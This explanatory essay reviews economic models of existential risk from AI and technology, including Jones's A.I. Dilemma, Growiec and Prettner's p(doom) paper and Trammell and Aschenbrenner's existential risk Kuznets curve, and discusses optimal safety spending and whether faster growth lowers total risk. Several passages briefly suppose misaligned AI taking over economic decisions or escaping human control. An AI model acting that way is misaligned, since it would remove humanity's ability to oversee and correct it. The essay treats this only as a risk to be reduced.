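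The equations in the March 2025 version seem to count ten years of protection but only one year of spending. If both are counted over ten years, the optimal spending shares given for the ten-year cases are correct for an initial risk ten times as large as the one assumed. The baseline share of 15.8 percent of GDP would then be optimal for a risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, spending would be worthwhile only if a year's GDP spent on safety would eliminate more than about 80 percent of the removable risk.

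Large safety budgets are therefore justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumes or people also give weight to future generations. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures and expects the danger within a decade could justify spending several percent of GDP if ξ is near one half.

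### What removing the risk would be worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first circulated in 2025) reaches the strongest conclusions about investment in alignment. It studies transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In its model, if transformative AI is not developed, AI poses no risk and the economy grows 1.75 percent a year. If it is developed, AI systems may take over the main decisions in the economy, and growth could then reach 20 to 30 percent a year. The takeover goes well only if the AI's goals match human interests and stay correctable afterwards.

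In their reference case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and growth after a takeover is 30 percent a year. Society should then accept a one-time risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the gamble would be worthwhile only if extinction were at least 196 years away. With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, the highest acceptable one-time risk is 45 percent.

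The 0.28 percent figure is so low largely because they place a very high value on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth no more than death. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 years in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Using 6 instead, with everything else in the reference case unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to about 16 percent. Their warning that society should develop transformative AI only if it is almost completely safe therefore depends on a very high value of life as well as a γ above 1.

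Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and calculate what society would pay to make it safe. Even with log utility, society would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This result is less sensitive to the value of life, and with Jones's figure of 6 society would still give up about 80 percent. Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world GDP, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal".

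That conclusion does not follow from willingness to pay alone. Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of removing the risk completely, but they do not model how much risk a given amount of research removes. In Jones's 2025 model, the optimal budget is zero when ξ is 10 percent, even though removing the risk would be just as valuable as in the baseline. Growiec and Prettner make a good case that effective safety research would be worth an enormous amount, but whether the next billion dollars would be well spent depends on the returns to that research.

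### Whether stopping is really safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that *The A.I. Dilemma* explores the trade-off between AI development and AI risk "assuming the tradeoff exists". In the December 2025 version of their paper, they describe a growing literature that uses "static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe". They point out that the world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. They argue that a permanent halt would leave those dangers in place and make an eventual catastrophe certain, while further development might reduce the dangers. Even returning to the technology of 1924, they add, would largely force humanity to relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century.

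The objection applies most directly to *The A.I. Dilemma* and to Growiec and Prettner's comparison of futures with and without transformative AI. It matters less for Jones's 2025 paper, where stopping is not an option.

In Jones's one-time gamble, the effect of existing dangers on the acceptable risk from AI depends on how large they are and whether AI eliminates them. Suppose γ is 2 and present technology carries a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the rough figure that Aschenbrenner uses. If AI leaves that danger unchanged, the acceptable risk rises only from 4.9 to 5.0 percent. A danger that exists with or without AI acts like a slightly higher discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner also point out. If AI eliminates the danger, the acceptable risk rises to 9.6 percent. With an existing hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year, eliminating it would raise the acceptable risk only to 5.4 percent.

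The objection therefore changes Jones's answer much only if existing dangers are fairly large and AI reduces them. Growiec and Prettner doubt both conditions. They note that AI could help design deadly pathogens as well as vaccines, and they judge the risk from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk that AI might remove. They do not derive this comparison from their model.

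Part of the disagreement is about what to maximise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how to make survival most likely over an unlimited future, regardless of when a catastrophe would happen. Jones measures welfare and discounts the future at 2 percent a year. In his calculation with γ = 2, a permanent hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year therefore lowers welfare in the future without AI by only about 5 percent.

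Jones could also reasonably reply that an AI system nobody has built can't escape human control. If the danger comes from building new systems, not building them avoids it entirely, however risky the rest of the world is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stagnation might be essentially safe in that case, and they count both *The A.I. Dilemma* and Jones's earlier "Russian roulette" model of research as examples. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the December 2025 version of their paper, quotes them as saying that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk "by avoiding advanced experiments altogether".

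The reply works best for a permanent halt before anyone builds a dangerous system. A temporary halt only postpones the risk unless something useful, such as progress in safety research, happens in the meantime. The reply is also weaker once a dangerous system is in use. In Jones's log-utility example, people stop using the AI after 40 years, keep an economy 55 times as rich, and face no further danger. If they had to keep the AI running to maintain that standard of living, the 1 percent annual hazard rate would continue after growth stopped, and their chance of surviving the following century would be 37 percent.

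## How a richer society changes what it spends on safety

In Jones's models, people who grow richer become less willing to risk their lives for more consumption. For the same reason, they may give up a larger share of output for safety. Suppose γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth four years of average consumption today. The same year would be worth about 6.5 years of their own consumption to people twice as rich, and 17 to people ten times as rich.

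Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this mechanism to argue that the present danger may be temporary. Even if every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous, a society that keeps raising its spending on safety may lower the hazard rate fast enough to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. They call this rise and fall of danger the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Their hazard function closely resembles the damage function in Nancy Stokey's 1998 model, in which pollution follows such a curve.

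Some evidence supports the general mechanism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes standard economic models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth, and reports that these models seem consistent with the data. It is much less clear whether the same holds for dangers that have never materialised.

### The planner's choice

In the December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, technology A grows at a steady rate g. Society could consume everything that its technology allows, but it may consume only a share x and give up the rest for safety. Consumption, C, is therefore A × x. Giving up consumption can mean paying for pandemic detection, for instance, or banning a production method that is cheap but dangerous. The hazard rate is proportional to

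A^a × x^p

The exponent a is positive, so better technology raises the hazard rate if x stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that p is greater than both 1 and a.

Assuming that p is above 1 gives safety spending diminishing returns. Assuming that p is also above a allows growth to lower the hazard rate without a cut in consumption. Since x equals C/A, the hazard rate is also proportional to A^(a−p) × C^p. If society holds consumption fixed and devotes all further growth to safety, the hazard rate therefore falls only if p is larger than a. With a = 1 and p = 2, doubling technology at constant consumption halves the hazard rate. If p is below a, the hazard rate rises even when all further growth goes to safety, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero.

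An imaginary planner chooses x in every year to maximise expected well-being, and discounts the future like an ordinary government. Suppose the planner considers giving up 1 percent of this year's consumption. The cost is 0.01 years of consumption. The benefit is a hazard rate about p percent lower for the year, which is worth 0.01 × p × δ × F. Here F is the value of humanity's whole future to the planner, measured in years of current consumption. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

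p × δ × F > 1

This rearranges Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first-order condition, the equation that identifies the best choice of x. While p × δ × F is below 1, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology at a rate of a × g per year. Once the product reaches 1, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep it there. The hazard rate then equals 1/(pF), so it falls at the same rate as F rises.

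### The rise and fall of risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with a = 1, p = 2, γ = 1.5, technology growth of 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent. They set the remaining parameters so that a year of life is worth about four years of consumption today and the current hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year. They take the hazard rate from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. In this simulation, the probability of survival from today onwards is about 65 percent.

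They report that probability and plot the hazard rate and the share consumed. Solving their equations with the same parameters gives approximate values for the rest of the path:

| Years from today | Output (today = 1) | Share consumed | Value of the future (F), in years of consumption | Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 210 | 0.11% | 0% |
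| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 280 | 0.18% | 3% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 54% | 360 | 0.14% | 11% |
| 125 | 12 | 29% | 460 | 0.11% | 16% |
| 225 | 90 | 8% | 720 | 0.07% | 23% |
| 325 | 670 | 2% | 1,120 | 0.04% | 27% |

Today p × δ × F is about 0.45, so a dollar spent on safety would bring only 45 cents of benefit. The product reaches 1 after about 25 years, when the hazard rate peaks.

More than 90 percent of total risk comes after the hazard rate peaks, because the rate then falls by only about half a percent a year, and even more slowly later. The speed of the decline therefore affects total risk much more than the height of the peak does. Safety spending also takes up more than nine-tenths of output after 225 years, so consumption is less than 8 times as high as today even though output is 90 times as high.

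The 65 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took γ, growth and the discount rate from the macroeconomics literature, but chose a and p partly to make the graph clear, with a peak around 25 years from now.

In the simulation, society spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate starts to fall. This is clearly unrealistic, since safety spending and the hazard rate have arguably both risen over the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fix this with a second hazard function, in which the first dollar of safety spending is extremely effective. With this function, spending rises gradually while the hazard rate is still going up. The change affects the early years, but in the long run the hazard rate and the share consumed fall at the same speed as before.

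### Why γ has to exceed 1

In this model, survival is possible only if γ is above 1. After the peak, the hazard rate equals 1/(pF), so the result depends on how F changes as people get richer.

When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and the value of the future in units of well-being approaches a constant. As consumption (C) grows, a given percentage of it adds less and less to well-being. F therefore grows in proportion to C^(γ−1). Consumption grows exponentially, so F does too, and the hazard rate falls exponentially towards zero.

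When γ is 1, F grows by only a roughly constant amount each year, so the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep total risk finite. When γ is below 1, extra consumption remains so valuable that F levels off. With γ = 0.5 and the other growth and risk parameters unchanged, F settles permanently at 100 years of consumption and the hazard rate at 0.5 percent a year. The planner prefers to consume more even though society could afford to be safer.

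Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the result to a much wider class of hazard functions. When γ is above 1, the hazard rate there also falls roughly in proportion to C^(1−γ), so survival requires consumption, C, to grow fast enough. It has to outpace t² if γ is 1.5, and t^10 if γ is 1.1. Any exponential growth eventually outpaces t^10, though it may take a very long time.

Most empirical estimates put γ above 1, including those Aschenbrenner cites from studies of asset prices and labour supply. But these studies describe people at present incomes, and the model's result depends on γ staying above 1 when people are many times richer. New goods might keep extra consumption more valuable than today's behaviour suggests. This uncertainty seems serious, because the result concerns the distant future and there are no data on how people that rich would behave.

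The discount rate strongly affects how likely survival is, but not whether it is possible. Late in the simulation, halving the discount rate would cut the hazard rate by 43 percent, while doubling the level of technology would cut it by only 13 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a proportional gain in wealth can lower the hazard rate more than an equal proportional gain in patience only if γ is above 2. With their values of a and p, γ has to be above 3.

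### How much depends on the returns to safety spending

In the long run, the hazard rate falls each year by

(p − a)(γ − 1)g / (p + γ − 1)

This equals γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption. In the table, a = 1, γ = 1.5 and g = 2 percent, while p varies. The last column is an approximate calculation from the same equations, assuming that the planner takes over today.

| p | Fall in the hazard rate from giving up the first 1% of output | Long-run growth of consumption | Long-run fall in the hazard rate | Probability of survival |
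|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% a year | 0.06% a year | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.40% | 65% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.73% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.86% | 95% |
| 86.7 | 58% | 2.0% | 0.98% | 99.5% |

The highest value, 86.7, is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's lower bound for p, derived from Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's estimate of what well-targeted spending could achieve. Raising p from 2 to 86.7 makes the long-run decline only about two and a half times as fast, since the decline cannot exceed (γ − 1)g, or 1 percent a year. But it reduces total risk by a factor of nearly 100, because a high p also lets the planner cut the hazard rate immediately. With p = 86.7, the best policy today is to give up about 3.5 percent of output, which lowers the hazard rate by about 95 percent.

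A higher p makes returns to safety spending diminish faster, but it also makes that spending far more effective, starting with the first dollar, so survival becomes more likely. With p = 86.7, spending the first 1 percent of output on safety removes 58 percent of the hazard, and the second removes another 24 percent of the original amount. With p = 2, each removes about 2 percent.

Survival is possible without diminishing returns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume p above 1 in their main model and allow p = 1 in an appendix. The following check extends their equations to values below 1, where each further sacrifice lowers the hazard rate by more than the one before. The planner might then jump to an extreme, giving up either nothing or almost everything.

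With γ above 1, there is still a single best x in each year, and the formula for the long-run decline still applies. As x shrinks, the well-being lost by giving up another unit rises in proportion to x^(−γ). The protection gained rises at most in proportion to x^(p−1), which is slower when p is positive. With p = 0.8 and a = 0.5, for instance, the hazard rate falls by 0.23 percent a year and survival is possible.

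The important condition is that p is above a. If both are 2, safety spending has diminishing returns but catastrophe is certain. The same is true if both are 1. With the simulation's other parameters, the planner would then let consumption rise to about 2.7 times today's level and devote all further growth to safety. But the hazard rate would stay at about 0.29 percent a year forever, because advancing technology would cancel out the extra protection.

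### Redundant safeguards

A constant p is mathematically convenient but does not describe how safety measures work, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a more concrete version. Each unit of consumption carries some risk of causing a catastrophe, and society can add safeguards to each unit. Every safeguard costs as much as the unit it protects and cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. If one safeguard halves the risk, two cut it to a quarter and ten to about a thousandth.

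The hazard rate again rises at first, then falls, eventually at a rate of (γ − 1)g, or 1 percent a year with the simulation's values. This is the fastest long-run decline possible in the main model for any value of p. The share of output that people consume also falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t. If each safeguard halves the risk, the planner adds one more safeguard per unit of consumption about every 23 years.

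This optimistic result depends on the safeguards failing independently. In practice, one mistake may defeat several of them. For example, if five monitoring systems share a blind spot, they protect against it no better than one would.

Both versions assume that enough spending can bring the hazard rate as close to zero as the planner wants. Suppose that spending cannot affect 1 percent of today's hazard rate, and that this part grows with technology at 2 percent a year. In about 230 years, it would be as large as the entire hazard rate is now, and it would keep growing. Catastrophe would therefore be certain eventually, whatever the values of p and γ. Jones's 2025 model also includes some risk that spending cannot remove, but only for a limited period.

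### Moving scientists as well as money

The December 2024 model leaves out safety research, but Aschenbrenner's 2019 model includes it. As technology and the population grow, the planner in the 2019 model decides how many people work as scientists and how to divide both scientists and other workers between consumption and safety.

If safety output lowers the hazard rate more strongly than consumption raises it (b above a), humanity can survive even with fixed shares, and the best policy mainly changes how fast the hazard rate falls. If γ is low enough, the planner may even move people out of safety over time.

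The planner's choices matter most when a is somewhat larger than b, which Aschenbrenner considers likely. In that case, catastrophe is certain if the shares of workers and scientists in safety stay fixed. If γ is above 1, the planner moves workers and scientists into safety until the share left in consumption approaches zero, and the hazard rate falls at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption, as in the later model. If γ is 1 or less, the planner still moves people into safety, but the hazard rate levels off above zero and catastrophe is certain.

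How fast the hazard rate can fall depends on the returns to research, which Aschenbrenner summarises as αλ/(1−φ). The table applies his formulas to his illustrative values of a = 0.4, b = 0.3, γ = 1.5 and population growth of 1 percent. The last column is based on a hazard rate that peaks at 0.1 percent a year and then falls at its long-run pace.

| Returns to research, αλ/(1−φ) | Hazard rate with fixed shares | Hazard rate with the best shares | Probability of surviving after the peak |
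|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | rises 0.13% a year | cannot fall in the long run | 0% |
| 0.5 | rises 0.15% | falls 0.03% a year | 3% |
| 1 | rises 0.20% | falls 0.11% | 41% |
| 2 | rises 0.30% | falls 0.28% | 70% |

Better research makes the hazard rate rise faster if society keeps the shares it devotes to safety fixed, because the economy grows faster and a larger economy is more dangerous. If society instead adjusts those shares according to the best policy, better research makes the hazard rate fall faster.

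In the first row, research returns are too low for any allocation to work. The cut-off is one third for these values of a and b. Cutting consumption exponentially could still contain the danger, but Aschenbrenner points out that life would eventually become worse than extinction. He finds this case "surprisingly possible", partly because research across many industries shows sharply diminishing returns.

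His simulation of the intermediate case produces a smoother curve than the later model. Today about 95 percent of workers and nearly all scientists are in the consumption sector. As people get richer, workers move into safety first and scientists follow later. The hazard rate keeps rising for some time after this shift begins, because the growing economy at first adds more risk than the additional safety work removes.

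### When governments do not act like the planner

The philosopher David Thorstad regards Aschenbrenner's early model as the best argument that the current danger is temporary, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of one of Thorstad's papers. But he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society that consumes less would not necessarily be safer from those risks.

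Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model withstands this criticism because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. That is a fair reply, but the model still assumes that society can offset the danger from technology by giving up consumption, and that this works strongly enough for p to exceed a. Someone who shares Thorstad's worry could reject that assumption and accept the rest of the model.

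Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley as arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The high estimates of p also suggest that spending is too low. If p were 86.7 and the hazard rate 0.1 percent a year, the planner would already be giving up several percent of output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk as of 2020, or roughly 0.00014 percent of global consumption. They think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even so, the gap between what the world spends and what the planner would spend is very large.

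The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives good reasons to expect governments to spend too little on safety. Future generations cannot vote or pay for their own protection. Each government hopes that others will pay for safety, since everyone benefits from it. Companies profit from new capabilities but capture little of the value of making them safe. The neglect of future generations matters least for the model, because its planner already discounts the future. The other failures would lead governments to spend less than even an impatient planner would.

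A rough calculation with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations shows how free-riding could lower the probability of survival. Suppose ten equal countries set their safety spending separately, each counting only the benefit to its own citizens. With p = 2, they start spending about 105 years from now instead of 25, by which time the hazard rate has reached 0.9 percent a year. The probability of survival falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent. With p = 10, it falls from 95 to 70 percent, and with p = 86.7 only from 99.5 to 96 percent. Highly effective safety measures therefore offset much of the harm from free-riding.

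These countries undervalue safety, but they spend more on it as they grow richer, so survival remains possible. If a government never raised the share of output it gives up for safety, the hazard rate would rise with technology forever, and catastrophe would be certain for any p.

Competition might reverse the effect of wealth. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. If a richer world offers a larger market for AI, growth could strengthen the incentive to race while also making people value safety more.

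Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their conclusion about the benefits of faster growth, but they argue that the policy failure has to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the extra safety effort that growth brings. Their argument doesn't require governments to behave optimally now, as long as they eventually weigh consumption against safety in roughly the right way. This is reasonable for dangers that build up over centuries, but less reassuring if the most dangerous period comes within a few decades, because correcting mistakes after that period would be too late.

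The abstract of the December 2025 revision keeps the wealth effect but gives it a smaller role. It lists two indirect ways that development can lower risk: growing willingness to pay for safety and faster technological solutions. The 2024 abstract also said that acceleration could raise risk under extreme policy failures, but the new one does not mention such failures.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing about severe regulation sooner, so the wealth effect does not support leaving dangerous technology unregulated. They say that the investor Marc Andreessen's writing might suggest that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and that their paper does not support this view.

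## When moving faster lowers total risk, and when it does not

Faster development can lower total risk even if nobody spends more on safety, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over time.

They begin with state risk alone. The hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. A level includes protective inventions as well as dangerous ones, such as the ability to detect new diseases alongside the ability to engineer pathogens. If technology advances at a speed of v units a year, society needs 1/v years to cross one unit. Total risk is therefore

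H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA

The first integral adds up danger year by year. The second adds it up level by level, with the hazard at each level fixed and speed appearing only in the denominator.

A made-up example has three dangerous levels, followed by complete safety:

| Level | Hazard rate | Years on the baseline path | Years at double speed | Years if society rushes, then waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
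| Early | 0.1% a year | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Late | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total risk H | | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Probability of survival | | 87% | 93% | 84% |

Doubling the speed is a balanced acceleration, meaning that every determinant of risk moves faster along the same path. It halves total risk, although the hazard rate peaks ten years earlier. In the last column, society reaches the middle level ten years early but leaves it on the original date, so it spends ten more years at the most dangerous level. Speeding up now raises total risk if progress then slows at a more dangerous point.

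A balanced acceleration cannot raise total risk in this model, and it lowers total risk if that total is finite. If total risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount, so catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration may make survival possible, but only if the speed-up keeps growing. For example, suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A. If A grows by a fixed amount each year, total risk is infinite, and doubling that amount doesn't help because it only halves an infinite total. If A grows in proportion to t², total risk is finite.

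### Standing still

If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any danger, the hazard rate stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Very slow growth can have the same result. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of safety spending, with a = 1, p = 2 and γ = 1.5, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than t⁵. Exponential growth is fast enough, but if technology grows in proportion to t⁴, catastrophe is still certain eventually, even though society keeps getting richer and safer.

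A society that stands still can go a very long time before a catastrophe. Suppose its hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year, and reaching complete safety requires going through a dangerous period in which the yearly hazard rates add up to 1. That period carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps within decades. Standing still would take 10,000 years to accumulate the same chance. If the society is going to go through the dangerous period anyway, it should do so quickly, but people who care mainly about the next few thousand years would prefer to stand still.

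Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that when γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain with or without growth, and growth can make it come sooner. With γ = 0.5, the long-run hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year, so the expected time until catastrophe is 200 years, compared with 1,000 years if growth stops today.

### A ten-year leap forward

For a sense of scale, they consider a sudden leap today to the technology that their simulation would otherwise reach in ten years. Technology jumps by 22 percent and then grows at 2 percent a year as before. The leap removes the danger of the skipped decade, which starts at about 0.1 percent a year and rises 2 percent annually:

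0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011

Total risk falls by 0.011, which multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.011. This raises the probability by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

A leap is the extreme case, because society spends no time at the skipped levels. Crossing the same range in five years instead of ten would gain about half as much as a leap.

The gain also takes a long time to arrive. Immediately after the leap, the hazard rate is 22 percent higher than it would have been. Solving their equations shows that the leap raises the chance of a catastrophe within the next 20 years by about half a percentage point. The leap lowers the cumulative chance only over horizons longer than about a century, by which time the hazard rate on the original path has fallen back to roughly its present level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their slides for a January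 2025 conference that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

The time horizon matters a good deal for AI. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, one commenter asked why the graphs cover hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk mostly cover 20 to 100. Over that shorter period, the leap makes things slightly worse.

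The long-run result is stronger when safety spending is chosen optimally. A planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect, so may spend more on safety at a given level of technology, even before the extra growth arrives.

### When safety follows the calendar

The accounting depends on the hazard at each level staying the same, or falling, when society arrives there sooner. It rises in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, in which capability grows as (1+t)^k while safety keeps to its fixed schedule of (1+t)^(−2). The hazard rate is therefore (1+t)^(k−2), and for any k below 1, total risk is

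H = ∫ (1+t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1−k)

| k | Capability at t = 9 (start = 1) | Total risk H | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | 10 or more | infinite | 0% |

The low percentages partly reflect an arbitrary starting hazard rate of 1 per unit of time. If that rate were a hundredth as high, survival would be 98 percent at k = 0.5, but still zero at k = 1.

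Adding up risk over capability levels shows why moving faster can be more dangerous. With k = 0.5, capability reaches 10 at t = 99. With k = 1, it reaches 10 at t = 9 and passes through that level 20 times as quickly. But safety measures have had much less time to improve, so the hazard rate there is 100 times as high. At that level, the faster path therefore carries five times as much risk per unit of capability.

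The result reverses if the same safety measures depend on technology instead of time. On the path with k = 0.5, the safety factor (1+t)^(−2) equals A^(−4). If safety actually follows A^(−4), faster growth in capability brings better protection sooner. Raising k from 0.5 to 1 then cuts total risk from 2 to 0.5 and raises the probability of survival from 14 to 61 percent.

In a mixed case, some safety progress comes with technology and the rest with time. Suppose a share s of the exponent comes with technology, so that the safety factor is A^(−4s) × (1+t)^(−2(1−s)):

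| Share of safety progress that comes with technology (s) | Survival at k = 0.5 | Survival at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 14% | 14% |
| 50% | 14% | 37% |
| 100% | 14% | 61% |

Speed makes no difference at 25 percent, because the protection technology brings then exactly offsets the danger it brings. That figure is specific to this example. In general, acceleration lowers total risk only if safety measures keep up with capability closely enough, though they don't have to keep up completely.

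The counterexample therefore depends on an assumption about returns to safety research. It sets η, the help that safety researchers get from better technology, to zero, and it also assumes that faster growth brings no extra safety effort.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the yield of safety research is constant, a fixed share of computing power spent on it adds the same amount of protection every month, however fast capability grows. So a laboratory that reaches a given capability in half the time arrives with half the safety knowledge.

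In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which requires scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which only requires time. In an extension of their model, a dangerous technology may also become safe while society waits, for instance because of AI safety research or new laws. They assume that larger scale never speeds this up and may slow it down, since the harms of large-scale technologies may be harder to mitigate. This assumption is at least as unfavourable to speed as the calendar-time assumption.

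They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. They prove that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The proof supports this form of regulation but does not establish how high the cap should be. If most learning comes from doing, the best cap might be fairly high.

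Koh and Sanguanmoo also note that the idea of buying time for safety work is widespread among frontier AI laboratories, and cite policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The policies are decent evidence of what the laboratories believe, but weaker evidence that safety research depends on time rather than on access to better models.

### When the advances themselves are dangerous

The effect of speed on total risk also changes if the danger comes from making an advance (transition risk) rather than from living with its results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give frontier virology and building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as examples of transition risk.

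In this model, the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of technological development. Dividing by v gives the risk at each level of technology, which is proportional to v^(ζ−1). The exponent ζ describes how the danger changes when society runs more experiments at once. If ζ is 1, two simultaneous experiments are as dangerous as two in a row. If ζ is above 1, running them simultaneously is more dangerous, perhaps because nobody can learn from the first before starting the second.

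The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of all future development, starting from a 65 percent chance of survival and holding safety policy fixed.

| ζ | Risk at each level | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | × 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | 74% |
| 1 | × 1 | 65% |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | 54% |
| 2 | × 2 | 42% |

Speed does not change total risk in the middle case, the "Russian roulette" model of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016). In this model, most new ideas are beneficial, but each carries a tiny chance of killing a great many people. If that chance is 0.1 percent and society develops 100 ideas, the probability of survival is about 90 percent, whether the work takes ten years or a hundred. Jones's later model of AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* has the same property.

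In the Russian roulette model, society can change the risk only by changing how many ideas it develops. When γ is above 1, people eventually stand to lose more than they gain from another idea, so the best policy is to stop at a finite level of technology. How fast society reaches that point does not affect the total risk.

Stopping and slowing down can thus have opposite effects. If all risk is transition risk, a complete halt is perfectly safe for any ζ above zero, because society never reaches the remaining dangerous levels. But with ζ = 0.5, moving at a quarter of the speed doubles the risk at every level society reaches. Over a limited period, slow development is still safer, because the hazard rate at a quarter of the speed is half as high.

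### How safety spending changes the threshold

If a planner adjusts safety spending optimally, acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is well above 1. When development speeds up, each measure that cuts the hazard by a given percentage prevents more danger, so the planner gives up more consumption. After this reaction, the hazard rate is proportional to v raised to the power

ζ(γ−1) / (p+γ−1)

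Dividing by v again gives the risk at each level. A brief acceleration therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below

1 + p/(γ−1)

With p = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. Suppose ζ is 2 and development briefly doubles its speed. The hazard rate would quadruple if the planner did not react. The planner cuts consumption by 43 percent, which leaves the hazard rate only 32 percent higher than before. Society passes through these levels in half the time, so the total risk it faces while doing so falls by about a third.

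A government seems unlikely to cut consumption by 43 percent because research had sped up. If it did not react, the same acceleration would double the risk at those levels.

A higher γ lowers the threshold, to 3 when γ is 2 and to 2 when γ is 3, even though it also makes people willing to give up more for safety as they grow richer. This is because, when γ is high, each further cut in consumption hurts much more than the last, so the planner responds to a sudden danger with only a small cut.

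The threshold of 5 has some further limits:

- It applies only once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety. Before then, the threshold is still 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, spending starts about 25 years from now, so the less favourable threshold applies today.
- It covers only brief accelerations. A longer one changes the value of the future, and so the planner's spending, in either direction.
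- Survival has its own requirement, that p exceed a + ζ. With p = 2 and a no lower than −1, ζ has to be below 3. Catastrophe is then already certain before ζ gets anywhere near 5.

The most questionable assumption is that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider two risky experiments that society can run in sequence or together, with ζ = 1 and p close to 1. Halving the risk of each experiment means halving consumption for two periods if they run in sequence, but for only one period if they run together, because the same sacrifice in consumption protects against both.

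This assumption is realistic for monitoring wastewater to detect new diseases, which reduces the danger by the same proportion however many laboratories are at work. It fails for safety equipment that every laboratory must have, because running twice as many experiments at once requires twice as much equipment. AI safety probably involves both kinds of measure. A method for detecting deception might work on many models without extra effort, whereas expert reviewers who spend a month testing each new model can't test ten at once. Faster development reduces total risk less when safety depends more on measures that must be repeated for each model.

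Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their paper is not a thorough study of transition risk, and that acceleration probably would not lower risk in some other plausible models.

### The risk-minimising growth rate

In the December 2025 version of the paper, which combines both kinds of danger, the growth rate that minimises risk is above zero and may be high. Below that rate, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, faster growth improves both consumption and survival, so there is no trade-off between them. Above it, faster growth increases risk.

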